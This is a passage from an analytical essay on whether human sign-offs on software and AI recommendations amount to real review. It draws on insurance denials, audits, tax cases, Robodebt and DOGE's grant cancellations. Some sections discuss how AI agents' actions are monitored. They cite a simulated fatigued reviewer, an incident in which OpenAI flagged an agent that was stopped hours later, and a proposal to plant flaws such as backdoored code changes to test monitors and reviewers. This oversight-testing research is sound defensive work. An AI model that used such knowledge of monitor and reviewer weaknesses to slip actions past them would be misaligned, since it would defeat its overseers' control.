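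ProPublica reported that Cigna's medical directors received a monthly scorecard showing how fast they had cleared PXDX cases. Mistakes were much less visible, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal. One patient, a physician, appealed after Cigna denied a claim for a $350 blood test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, and an outside reviewer overturned it seven months after the test.

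Another part of Cigna's business decides in advance whether to cover treatment under Medicare Advantage, a form of American public health insurance run by private companies. ProPublica later reported that patients there appealed about one in five denials, and that about 80% of those appeals overturned Cigna's decision. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the other denials were probably sounder on average. But when a patient pays the bill and gives up, the insurer has little reason to find out whether it made a mistake.

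American government departments had a similar imbalance even without software recommendations. They give staff purchase cards, which work like company credit cards, for small and routine purchases. An approving official has to review each cardholder's monthly statement. Spending on the cards grew from about $1 billion in 1994 to more than $16 billion in 2003. GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2004) found that the only real performance measures concerned prompt payment and the rebates that departments earned from the banks. For approving officials, reviewing statements fell under "other duties as assigned". One official was responsible for 1,526 cardholders, who generated an average of more than 700 statements a month. Reviewing those at ten minutes each would take nearly 120 hours a month.

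GAO's *Purchase Cards* (2002), an earlier audit of the Air Force, checked a sample of transactions at four bases for documents showing that the approving official had reviewed them. Between 69% and 87% failed, depending on the base, though some officials may have read statements without leaving evidence. In other cases, people knew about a problem and did nothing. For example, someone responsible for an account knew about a $2,443 payment to a pawnshop towards a sapphire ring, but nobody disputed it.

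Officials at these bases averaged between four and seven accounts each, in line with the Defense Department's guideline, but one official had 31. In July 2002, the Air Force asked its bank to suspend over 4,000 accounts until cardholders and officials had finished their checks. The suspensions gave officials a strong reason to complete the reviews, though not necessarily to read the statements. Software can enforce a deadline in this way much more easily than it can ensure that someone reads carefully.

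Poor records don't always mean bad purchases. In 2017, GAO's *Government Purchase Cards* estimated that 22% of small purchases in 2014 lacked complete approval documents, but found little evidence of fraud. The Interior Department refused to require more paperwork because it thought this would cost more than it saved. The government had tightened its controls since the earlier audits, so the lack of evidence of fraud doesn't show that the missing reviews had been unnecessary.

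### When each approver relies on the others

An approver who is short of time may rely on the other approvers to find problems. For example, the head of credit assumes the team leader checked the borrower's income, while the team leader assumes the head of credit will catch anything serious.

Some judges in a 1979 survey reasoned that they should generally approve warrants because the police knew the facts best and a trial judge would examine the case later. De Figueiredo and colleagues doubt that the later check catches many mistakes. They cite an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in three states, in which defendants got physical evidence excluded in only 0.69% of cases. Many of the other searches were presumably lawful, but with so few exclusions, a judge approving a warrant has little reason to assume that someone else will fix an error.

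The Air Force even paid its card bills before anyone had finished checking them. A finance officer certified each bill within a few days of its arrival, and cardholders and approving officials reviewed it afterwards. The finance officer was therefore relying on later reviews, but in most of GAO's sample there was no adequate evidence that these had taken place.

Software adds another apparent check. At the company He and colleagues studied, people reviewing changes late in the study period would usually have had an automated review to rely on as well. This may have encouraged some of them to approve without comment, although the study didn't test that explanation.

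An analyst, a team leader and the head of credit might all sign off on a large loan at the lender, which makes the file look safer even if all three read only the same software-written summary.

### When more review catches fewer mistakes

If approvers get tired or rushed, sending them more cases can let more mistakes through. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, makes this argument with a simulated person who reviews the actions of AI agents. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews, *C*. After that, each further review lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. After ℓ reviews, the chance is:

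*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

If *C* is 25, the chance falls to 60% by the 45th review and to 20% by the 65th. Software scores 125 actions for risk and sends the riskier ones to the reviewer. If it sends too few, dangerous actions go ahead unreviewed, but if it sends too many, the reviewer is too tired to catch them. The best choice lies between these extremes:

| Reviews before tiring (*C*) | Best share to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed if the reviewer sees everything |
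|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

These results come from a simulation, and Turan chose the fatigue curve instead of measuring it in people. The decline in refusals during Anthropic's experiment fits the general idea but doesn't establish where a real reviewer's limit lies. The simulation also uses an unusually dangerous set of actions. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 needed a person's approval or should not have gone ahead at all. The best share of actions to send for review could be very different when nearly all of them are harmless.

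The lender faces the same choice even if its team leaders never get tired. Suppose a team leader's 300 cases include 12 bad loans, and a ten-minute review catches half of them, or six. The lender then adds 300 safer cases, of which three are bad, and the time for each review falls to five minutes. The team leader will find about seven of the 15 bad loans if a five-minute review catches 45% of them, but only four or five if it catches 30%. The extra cases are worth sending to the team leader only if the shorter review catches more than 40% of bad loans, but the lender can report that people review twice as many loans either way.

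### Whether a stable error rate means sound review

The software company looks like a counterexample because human review became thinner there while the share of changes that reversed earlier ones (reverts) fell slightly. If reviewers had been letting through many more serious faults, developers would probably have had to undo more of the code.

He and colleagues reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. It is much weaker evidence that the reviews were sound. The AI may have written better code than people did, or the automated reviews may have caught what people missed. Human reviewers may also never have caught many serious faults, in which case the company lost little when they reviewed less.

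Counting reverts also misses many faults, because someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change and decide to undo that change instead of patching it. He and colleagues warn that the revert rate can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. The rate can also fall while the number of failures grows. They estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 40% while all changes rose by about 80%, so the share of changes that were reverted fell.

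The lender could misread its own results in the same way. For the first year after reviews fall to five minutes, most of the loans that default will be ones that team leaders approved when they had ten minutes. Even after that, better software could hide worse review. Suppose 4% of recommendations used to be bad and team leaders caught half of them, so 2% of recommendations became bad loans. If the software improves until 2.5% are bad, but team leaders now catch a fifth of those, 2% of recommendations still become bad loans.

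## What an approval record can prove

The hypothetical lender can't tell from a steady rate of bad loans whether its team leaders still read the files, because better software can mask the effects of worse review. The lender does have a signature for every loan they approved. American audit regulators and tax judges have both considered what such a signature proves, and they reached nearly opposite conclusions.

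### Why auditors discount a signature

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its staff told auditors in *Considerations for Audits of Internal Control Over Financial Reporting* (2013) that confirming a sign-off provides "little or no evidence by itself" that a manager's review works.

The warning followed inspections of 309 audits. In 46 of them, the audit firm had too little evidence for its opinion on the company's internal controls, and in 39 of those it also had too little for its opinion on the accounts. Some firms had relied heavily on managers' reviews without considering whether those reviews addressed the main risks.

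PCAOB staff expect an auditor to first ask whether a review is designed to catch an important error if a competent person carries it out as planned. A manager who compares each branch's revenue with its forecast is more likely to notice an error than one who compares only the company's total. The auditor also considers how large a difference must be before the manager investigates it, how often the review happens, and whether the manager has the skill and authority to carry out the review.

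The auditor then tests whether the review works in practice. In one of the staff's examples, the head of accounts at each of a company's four branches compares expenses with the forecast and the previous year every month, investigates any large difference and discusses the results with the chief financial officer. The auditor picks some of these reviews, obtains the same figures and repeats the comparison. If the auditor finds a difference that needed explaining, the branch's records should show that someone noticed it and followed it up. The auditor also tests the system that produced the figures, because even a careful review can miss problems if the figures are wrong.

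At the lender, an auditor could pick 25 approved loans, open the original documents and note what a careful team leader should have questioned. The auditor would then look for evidence that the team leader had questioned it. The lender's steady default rate would not replace this work. PCAOB staff reminded auditors that they can't infer that a control works from finding no errors in the accounts.

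The alert explained how to apply an existing auditing standard, which the PCAOB later renumbered AS 2201. COSO's 2026 guidance on generative AI takes a similar approach, distinguishing managers who redo the AI's work from those who only look at its output.

### Why a court accepted a signature

In *Computer Sciences Corp. v. Commissioner* (*United States Tax Court Reports*, 2025), a company tried to overturn a $45.6 million penalty by arguing that the person who approved it had not thought about it properly. Under Section 6751(b) of the American tax code, enacted in 1998, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) can't charge many penalties unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed the penalty has personally approved it in writing.

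Computer Sciences sold a business at a large profit, then arranged transactions that it said produced a $651.2 million loss to offset the gain. In March 2017, an IRS agent rejected the loss and proposed a penalty. The agent's supervisor signed the proposal the same day and approved the penalty in writing three more times over the next two months.

The company accepted that the supervisor had signed in time, but argued that "bare signatures" were not enough. A taxpayer can avoid this penalty by disclosing the relevant facts and having a reasonable basis for its position. The agent had completed a worksheet with a question about whether the company had attached either of two disclosure forms to its tax return. The company had used a different form, so the agent answered no, which under the instructions meant skipping the question about a reasonable basis. The supervisor signed the worksheet.

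Computer Sciences called this a "check-the-box exercise" and argued that the supervisor should have made a reasoned decision about the facts and explained it in writing. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows courts to set aside arbitrary decisions by government agencies.

The court ruled for the IRS. The tax code requires personal approval in writing, and the court found that it doesn't specify how much time or effort the supervisor must spend. Other courts have added a timing requirement, because an approval means nothing if the supervisor can no longer refuse. The Tax Adviser's *IRS met written-supervisory-approval requirement for penalty* lists five federal appeals courts that take this view. But no court had required a particular depth of review.

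The court gave four reasons for rejecting the argument about arbitrary decisions, and considered each sufficient on its own:

- The Act's rules on court review don't apply when the Tax Court decides how much a taxpayer owes.
- The supervisor's approval wasn't the agency's final decision. The IRS appeals office considered the case afterwards and issued the formal notice almost four years after the first signature.
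- The company could already challenge the approval in the Tax Court, so it didn't need a separate route.
- The IRS's file showed that the supervisor had considered the company's defence.

For the last reason, the court looked at the kind of evidence an auditor would want. The supervisor first signed a day before the company met the IRS team to explain its defence, so that signature is poor evidence that the supervisor had weighed the defence. But the supervisor's handwritten notes recorded the company's argument that it had flagged the issues. The supervisor attended another meeting on 7 April, the company sent a further submission on 12 April, and the supervisor approved the penalty again on 21 April. The court also noted that a regulation required one of the two forms, so the supervisor only had to check whether the company had attached one.

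The ruling is less alarming because the U.S. Tax Court can still decide at trial whether Computer Sciences had a reasonable basis for its position. It can judge the penalty itself without knowing how well the supervisor thought about it. At the lender, no one routinely decides a loan again after a team leader approves it, so a careless approval does more damage.

The supervisor's refusal also would not have ruled out the penalty, because an IRS lawyer could have proposed it later with the approval of the lawyer's own supervisor.

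An auditor wants to know whether a review is likely to catch the next error, while the court had to decide whether the IRS had met a legal condition for one penalty. A signature can be good evidence that an organisation followed its procedure but very weak evidence that the procedure works.

### Whether courts may ask what the approver considered

American courts faced a similar problem in the 1930s, when the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum fees for firms that sold livestock at the Kansas City stockyards. The firms complained that the Secretary had signed the order without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v. United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that the order would be invalid if this was true, because the law required a full hearing and "the one who decides must hear". Subordinates could collect and analyse the evidence, but the Secretary had to consider it before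 deciding.

The case returned to the Supreme Court in 1938. By then the Secretary had testified to dipping into the bulky record, reading the firms' written arguments and discussing the case with officials. The Court declined to investigate how thoroughly the Secretary had studied it. It set the order aside because the Secretary had adopted findings prepared by the officials who argued the government's side, without giving the firms a fair chance to answer them.

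*United States v. Morgan* (1941) concerned a later order on the same fees. A lower court had let the firms question the Secretary at length about how the decision was made, and the Supreme Court held that it should not have done so. Courts don't question judges about how they reached their judgments, and the Supreme Court thought the Secretary deserved the same respect. Later decisions allow this kind of questioning in exceptional cases, such as when there is strong evidence of bad faith.

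Officials covered by the Morgan cases must therefore consider the evidence, but the people affected can seldom question them in court about whether they did, so a written record made at the time is much more important. The lender's board and internal auditors, however, can ask a team leader exactly what the leader read.

The Morgan cases leave open how much of the analysis an approver may delegate to software. The 1936 decision allowed officials to rely on subordinates who sifted the evidence, and a program that summarises a file does similar work. The 1938 decision suggests more caution if the summary comes from someone who wants a particular answer and the person affected never sees it.

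### Penalties that no supervisor approves

The IRS imposes most of its penalties without anyone approving them. It imposed 38.2 million penalties on individuals, estates and trusts in the 2023 fiscal year. More than 98% were of four kinds that it generally imposes by computer, according to the Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Require an Employee to Determine and a Supervisor to Approve All Negligence* (2024). Section 6751(b) exempts several penalties from approval by name, including those for filing or paying late, as well as any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means".

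There is a good case for exempting late-payment penalties from supervisor approval. The penalty depends on the amount and the date, so a supervisor would have almost nothing to judge. Approving all 38.2 million penalties at five minutes each would also occupy about 1,800 people full time.

The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Clarify That Supervisory Approval Is Required Under IRC § 6751(b) Before Proposing* explains that Congress required approval to stop IRS employees from using penalties as a bargaining chip to encourage taxpayers to settle. A program that sends the same notice to everyone who pays late doesn't use penalties this way.

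The current regulation, which appears in CustomsMobile's *Supervisory and higher level official approval for penalties*, treats a penalty as automatic, and so exempt from supervisor approval, if an IRS program generates the notice that proposes it. A supervisor must approve the penalty if the taxpayer challenges it or the underlying tax, and an IRS employee considers the challenge before the IRS charges the penalty or issues a formal notice that includes it. Writing only to ask for more time does not count as a challenge, so the penalty can still go ahead without a supervisor's approval.

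The National Taxpayer Advocate, who leads an independent office within the IRS, accepts automation for mechanical penalties but objects to it for negligence penalties, which are 20% of the tax underpaid because of negligence. An IRS program compares tax returns with reports from third parties, such as banks, and proposes the penalty if a taxpayer leaves out reported income for a second year in a row. But negligence depends on whether the taxpayer made a reasonable attempt to comply, and the program can't detect whether the bank sent its form to an old address or put the wrong figure on it.

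The IRS relies on taxpayers to raise these points, but some have moved and never receive the notice. Others accept that they owe the tax without realising that they must reply separately to avoid the penalty. The Taxpayer Advocate Service's *Reconsidering the IRS's Approach to Supervisory Review* (2023) adds that the IRS sometimes receives a reply in time but doesn't process it before imposing the penalty.

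The regulation's wording makes that last problem worse. A penalty still counts as automatic if no employee considers the taxpayer's challenge. A backlog of unopened letters can therefore remove the need for approval even when the taxpayer asked for a person to review the penalty.

The Advocate's claim that a computer cannot assess negligence is a fair objection to this program, which only compares figures, though it may not hold for all future software. Even much better software would need to receive the taxpayer's explanation before it could judge that explanation.

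The Advocate also wants supervisors to approve penalties before the IRS first proposes them in writing, so that approval isn't an afterthought when a taxpayer complains. In December 2025, the U.S. House of Representatives passed the *Fair and Accountable IRS Reviews Act*, which would require this. According to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Fines' Supervisory Review Blessed by Bipartisan House Vote* (2025), the bill's sponsor argued that the regulation had let too many officials approve penalties and had reduced accountability. The bill was pending in the Senate in early 2026, according to the IRS. Earlier approval would make it harder to use an unapproved penalty as a threat, but it wouldn't ensure that the supervisor reads the case.

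### What a log adds to a signature

To learn more than a signature can show, the lender has to record what the team leader did before signing. Its system could log when they opened the file, which documents they looked at, what reasons they gave and whether they changed the recommendation.

Such a log can disprove a careful review more easily than it can prove one. At 240 words a minute, a 6,000-word file takes 25 minutes to read. A team leader who approves the loan after three minutes has had time to read only about an eighth of it at that speed. Cigna's reported average of 1.2 seconds a claim was powerful evidence against careful review for the same reason. But if the file stayed open for 25 minutes, the team leader may have read all of it or spent the time on something else, such as a phone call.

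The list of opened documents has the same weakness. It can show that a team leader who had no other copy of the bank statements didn't check them, but it can't show that a team leader who opened them read them.

Written reasons are better evidence of a review if they contain something that wasn't in the recommendation. A general reason such as "Strong cash flow supports the loan" proves little, because the approver could have copied it from the software's summary or had software write it. "The March statement shows payments to a second lender, so I asked the borrower for that contract" is much better evidence, and an auditor can check whether the borrower sent the contract.

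The log also has to show when each step happened. In a fiscal 2025 audit of the US Government Publishing Office, KPMG found that a supervisor had not done the final review of one departing employee's paperwork. Someone completed the review after the auditors pointed this out, more than 171 days after the employee had left. Anyone who later saw only the completed form could have assumed that the review was done on time. The lender should therefore keep the original times and prevent approvers from changing them.

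A prompt review may not lead to prompt action. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI's monitoring system flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent's run two and a half hours after that. A log that ended when the review began would have made the response look excellent. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report the whole delay, from the agent's action to an effective remedy.

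They also suggest watching for sudden increases in that delay. If an incident produced 5,000 flags and reviewers could check only 50 a week, the backlog would take nearly two years to clear. Reviewers could probably work faster in an emergency, but a growing delay would still be an early sign that they were overloaded.

A log becomes less informative if managers set targets based on it. If the lender requires at least ten minutes per file, some team leaders will read more carefully and others will leave the file open while they do something else.

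### What an override rate leaves out

The override rate, the share of recommendations that approvers reject or change, is easy to calculate from a log. It is also easy to misread, because it doesn't show whether the approvers were right. Each of these three team leaders reviewed 1,000 invented cases and refused ten:

| Team leader | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones refused | Sound ones refused | Override rate | Share of errors caught |
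|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 100% |
| B | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1% | 0% |
| C | 100 | 10 | 0 | 1% | 10% |

The lender's monthly report would show the same override rate for all three team leaders. Team leader A caught every error. B made the results worse by refusing ten good loans and approving ten bad ones. C was right every time they refused a loan, but approved 90 bad ones.

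A minimum override rate wouldn't solve this. If the lender required everyone to refuse at least 2% of cases, A could comply only by refusing ten sound loans. After refusing 20 loans, C would still approve at least 80 bad ones.

An override rate of zero is more informative if the lender already knows that some recommendations were wrong. If an investigation finds 20 bad loans in a month and the team leaders refused nothing, they missed all 20. But the lender learned about the errors from the investigation, not from the override rate.

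### Checking the cases where everyone agreed

The lender can start by re-examining the ten refusals, which would show that A's were justified and B's were not. This check would not distinguish A from C, because the errors C missed are all among the 990 approved loans.

Suppose another team leader, D, also refused ten of 1,000 cases, and all ten refusals were right. The lender has a second reviewer check a random sample of 200 of D's 990 approvals. If the reviewer finds four bad loans, the best estimate is that D missed about 20. D therefore caught ten of about 30 errors, or about a third.

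That estimate is rough because it rests on four errors in a sample of 200. D could plausibly have missed between about 8 and 50 errors, so the true catch rate could be between 17% and 56%. At two hours a loan, the second reviews take 400 hours, or about ten weeks of one person's time. The lender could reduce the work by reviewing more of the loans that look risky and fewer of the others, as long as it allows for the uneven sampling when it calculates the total.

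The second reviewer will miss some errors too. If they catch only half, the sample probably contained eight errors rather than the four they found, and D probably missed about 40 overall. D's estimated catch rate then falls from 33% to 20%. A second reviewer who relies on the software's summary may repeat D's mistakes, so they should work from the original documents and record an answer before they see D's.

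Who the second reviewer reports to also matters. PCAOB staff warn that people who test a control are less objective if they report to those who operate it. At the lender, a reviewer who reports to the head of credit may hesitate to find that the head of credit approved a bad loan.

With this method, the lender chooses the sample after the approver has decided, so approvers can't take special care over only the cases that will be reviewed. If the prospect of a second review makes them more careful with every case, that also benefits the lender.

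### Planting errors whose answers are known

In a seeded-error test, the person who planted the error already knows what is wrong, so the test doesn't depend on a second reviewer finding it. The lender might take a sound application and change one bank statement so that it conflicts with the stated income. If the team leader approves the loan without questioning the conflict, they have missed the error.

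For the lender, the important difference between the airport and laboratory tests described earlier is whether staff know which items are tests. Airport screeners know that fictitious weapons may appear, but not in which bags. Clinical laboratories generally know which samples are tests, but not what the results should be. The laboratory test is a good way to find out whether staff can do the work. The airport test also gives some idea of whether they are paying attention, and an approver's attention is usually more in doubt than their ability.

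In their November 2026 proposal for AI companies, Pistillo and colleagues want to test routine review as well as the people who authorise major decisions. Testers would place flaws, such as a code change with a hidden way in for attackers, among the ordinary work of AI agents and count how many got past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers.

A combined result for monitors and human reviewers can hide which of them is failing. Suppose two companies each plant 100 flaws as a test, and people review only what the monitors flag. At the first company, the monitors flag 90 flaws and the reviewers recognise half of those, so it catches 45. At the second, the monitors flag only 50 but the reviewers recognise 90% of those, so it also catches 45. The first company needs better human review and the second needs better monitors, so each should publish the share of flaws its monitors flag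 separately from the share of flagged flaws its reviewers recognise.

Even a small test can be useful. In the earlier example, the head of credit caught 3 of 20 planted errors, or 15%. The 95% Wilson interval, a common method, gives a range of roughly 5% to 36% for the true rate, slightly narrower than the cautious range given earlier. That range is too wide to show whether the head of credit is better than a colleague who caught five, but the result is strong evidence against the lender's original guess that reviewers catch half of all errors. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of catching three or fewer out of 20 would be about 0.1%.

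The lender must also count the sound loans refused, so that nobody can get a perfect score by refusing everything.

People look harder when they suspect a test, so an announced test in March mainly measures how carefully they work that month. The lender could reduce this problem by planting a few errors every month without saying where. If each team leader received five a month, that would make 60 a year among about 3,600 real cases. For a team leader who caught 30 of the 60, the plausible range for the true detection rate would be about 38% to 62%.

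Regular tests would also give approvers some feedback. A team leader who checks carefully may go weeks without finding a real error, but would find planted ones more often and be told afterwards about any they missed. The lender would need to keep testing, especially after changing its software. PCAOB staff criticised audit firms that tested risky controls months before the end of the year and then only asked whether anything had changed.

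Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones. If the lender always plants an obviously forged invoice, its team leaders will learn to look for forged invoices and may still accept an inflated stock valuation. The lender could make the test more realistic by copying errors from old loans that went wrong, and could compare the results with those from second reviews. If a team leader catches 60% of planted errors but second reviews suggest that the same leader catches only 20% of real ones, the planted errors are probably too easy or too recognisable, and the lender shouldn't rely on the 60% figure.

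## Who has answered for approved decisions that went wrong

Planted errors can expose careless approval before it causes harm, but accountability in Bovens's sense also depends on what happens after a harmful decision. Three failures are documented well enough to show who had to answer for them: the use of software to end payments for nursing care in the United States, Australia's Robodebt scheme, and the cancellation of about 1,400 American humanities grants. In each, someone had the formal power to refuse what the software or its users proposed.

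### UnitedHealth and the predicted discharge date

In 2019, 85-year-old Frances Walter was recovering from a shattered shoulder in a Wisconsin nursing home. Her Medicare Advantage insurer, Security Health Plan, had hired NaviHealth to manage this kind of care. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, estimated that Walter would be ready to leave in 16.6 days, and on the 17th day the insurer stopped paying. According to her medical notes, she was in severe pain and couldn't dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help.

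Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the medical news site STAT told Walter's story in 2023 articles reproduced in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*. More than a year after the denial, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that Walter was entitled to thousands of dollars for over three weeks of treatment. By then she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes.

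UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, had no part in that denial because it didn't buy NaviHealth until 2020. The evidence about UnitedHealth's own conduct comes from later years.

nH Predict compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical abilities with those of similar people in a database of six million past patients. It then predicts how long the patient will stay. Even a prediction that is right on average will be too short for many patients, especially the sickest. Past stays are also a poor measure of recovery, because some of those patients went home when their money or insurance ran out.

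At NaviHealth, a case manager collected the medical records, ran the software, and either asked for more care or recommended ending payment. A company physician then made the final decision and was therefore the approver. Two days before Walter's denial, a NaviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she no longer qualified for care.

Under UnitedHealth, NaviHealth gave case managers a target based on the software's predictions. In 2022, their patients' stays had to be within 3% of the predicted total, and in 2023 the target narrowed to less than 1%. Under the 2023 target, if the software predicted a total of 100 days for ten patients, they could stay for about 101. If one of them needed an extra five days of antibiotics, the other nine would have to leave a total of four days early for the case manager to meet the target.

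Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could lose their jobs for missing the target. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said NaviHealth fired her in 2023 for missing performance goals, including this target, and for late paperwork. The company replied that the target was one of several measures and that it didn't apply the target to any individual patient's care.

The target put pressure on the case managers who made recommendations, so it could affect a case before the physician saw the file. A case manager who expected trouble for requesting more days might not request them, and the physician would then see a file in which nobody had disagreed with the software. Some case managers did disagree, and complained that one physician kept overruling them. A supervisor told them that this physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". NaviHealth said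 it was unaware of the complaints and that it trained its physicians to read every document.

UnitedHealth's main defence is that medical directors decide whether to deny care based on Medicare's criteria, not on a tool or a performance goal. The directors have that authority formally, but a physician has little real authority if colleagues have already tailored the file to match the date the tool predicted. As at Cigna, carelessly approving a denial also saved the insurer money.

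Patients could appeal, but an appeal didn't necessarily make anyone at the insurer explain the denial. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, stopped paying for Dolores Millam's care in 2020, shortly after the 15 days the software had predicted. Her doctor had told her to keep weight off her broken leg for at least six weeks. She lost two appeals before a judge ruled that the insurer should pay for her treatment in full. By then, the bill was almost $40,000. The official record of the hearing mentions no argument from UnitedHealthcare.

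An appeal also settles only one denial. Gloria Bent won two appeals for her husband, who was recovering from brain surgery, but a third denial came a few days after the second win, and she lost that appeal. Medicare's regulator has since told insurers that they can't end this kind of care based on a prediction alone, and that a qualified clinician must first reassess the patient.

Patients and the estates of people who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023. Their *Amended Complaint* (2024) alleges that the company used nH Predict to deny care because it knew nobody would hold it accountable for wrongful denials. Clough reported in *UnitedHealth Can't Escape All Claims In AI Denial Suit* (2025) that a federal judge let the breach of contract claims proceed. According to Midpage's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc* (2025), the judge held that federal law displaced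 several other claims.

The surviving claims depend on who actually made the decisions. The plaintiffs say UnitedHealth's plan documents promised that clinicians would decide (Chipman and Graham, 2026, *AI in insurance coverage decisions*). In March 2026, the judge ordered the company to hand over internal records on whether the tool's design allowed it to override doctors' judgement (Law360, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*).

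The case was still at an early stage that autumn. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026), a magistrate judge let UnitedHealth amend its defence on 1 September and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts. The court had not yet decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients, or whether physicians had made the decisions in any meaningful sense.

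### Robodebt and the minister who relied on advice

Australian welfare payments depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave a total for the year. Robodebt's basic mistake was that its software divided that total evenly across 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported.

A hypothetical worker earned A$26,000 in six months and then lost the job. For the next 13 fortnights, the worker truthfully reported no income and received A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The software would spread the earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. If benefits stopped at that level of income, the software would generate a demand for the full A$6,500, although the worker owed nothing.

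Before Robodebt, staff investigated mismatches like this, for example by asking an employer for pay records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to disprove the average, sometimes for a job that had ended years earlier.

The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly A$4,000 each. The government had collected about A$751 million of this. It refunded the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid A$112 million in compensation. In September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

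No official meaningfully approved each debt, so the approval that mattered was the one for the scheme. Scott Morrison, then social services minister and later prime minister, took the proposal to cabinet in 2015. A Royal Commission, an independent inquiry that can compel people to testify, reported on the scheme in July 2023. It found that Morrison had been told in an earlier briefing that the plan would need a change in the law, and in the final proposal that it wouldn't. In the commission's view, he should have asked why, and by not asking he allowed cabinet to be misled.

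The commission also found that Kathryn Campbell, who headed the department that ran the scheme, knew the proposal was misleading and stayed silent. It concluded that Alan Tudge, a later minister, had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism. These findings carried no penalties, so the commission referred some people to bodies that could investigate further. It put the referrals in a sealed chapter to avoid prejudicing future cases.

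In 2024, the Australian Public Service Commission, which oversees government employees, found that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had broken its code of conduct a total of 97 times. Those still in the public service could face fines or demotion, but the commission had no power to punish the others.

Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* recounts that six people were referred to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, which at first declined to investigate. The Commission later reversed that decision. Its *NACC publishes investigation report into Robodebt referrals* (2026) announced that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, a finding that is not a criminal conviction. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* identifies the two as the officials Mark Withnell and Serena Wilson, and reports no such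 finding against Morrison.

Kylie Kilgour, who led the anti-corruption body's investigation, cleared Morrison of breaching any duty of honesty or good faith because she did not accept that he should have realised the proposal was misleading. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which strongly disagrees with her, quotes the sealed chapter as saying that Morrison had failed in his responsibility to make sure that cabinet was properly informed and that the scheme was lawful. Morrison welcomed Kilgour's findings and said in a statement quoted in AAP's *Grossly disappointing robodebt victim's despair*, "I relied upon, and followed, that advice."

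At the invented lender, a team leader can't justify a loan by saying that the system recommended it. Morrison's similar defence, that he had relied on advice, was enough to clear him of corruption because the main issue was dishonesty, and an approver who trusts bad advice may be honest. It wasn't enough for the Royal Commission, which could only criticise him but applied a stricter test by judging whether he had done a minister's job.

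Eleven years passed between the cabinet proposal for Robodebt and the corruption findings. All the investigations recommended in the sealed chapter had finished by 2026, according to Canberra Daily's *Revealed* (2026). In *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), Australian MP Kate Chaney was still calling for a law to govern the government's use of automated decisions.

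### The humanities grants and a borrowed signature

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) is an American agency that funds research, museums and teaching. In April 2025, about 1,400 of its grant recipients received letters cancelling their funding. The letters carried the name of the acting chair, Michael McDonald, who had legal authority over grants. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) later used emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony to examine who had actually made the decision.

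It concluded that the decisions came from Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh. Both belonged to the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created by executive order. Fox first searched the grants for keywords. The two then used ChatGPT to look for links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), which the president had ordered agencies to stop funding.

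Fox and Cavanaugh asked ChatGPT whether each grant related "at all" to DEI, and told it to answer in under 120 characters with a yes or no and a brief explanation. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*, they didn't give it a definition of DEI. They combined its answers with ratings from NEH staff, then added grants that the staff had not linked to DEI. They admitted they did not understand the method.

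McDonald saw the lists and recommended keeping some grants, but Fox and Cavanaugh rejected that advice. One grant on the final list was for teaching about the Holocaust, and McDonald testified that it was neither related to DEI nor wasteful. Days before the letters went out, Fox told him that DOGE would carry out the plans that week and would "prefer that you remain on our side". McDonald replied to DOGE that it was "your decision" whether to stop funding any project on the list. Fox then drafted the letters and sent them under McDonald's name.

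McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". Judge Colleen McMahon didn't believe him, partly because he couldn't explain why some grants had survived and others hadn't. She called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". Congress had given power over the grants to the chair, and the president's orders allowed DOGE only to advise agencies. The terminations therefore exceeded DOGE's legal powers, even though every letter carried the name of the official with authority over the grants.

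This ruling is compatible with the Tax Court's acceptance of a supervisor's bare signature on a penalty, because the two courts were answering different questions. The tax supervisor could have refused to sign, and the dispute was about how carefully the supervisor had considered the penalty, whereas McDonald had no power to stop the terminations. A court that declines to judge how carefully an approver reviewed a decision may still consider whether the approver could have rejected it.

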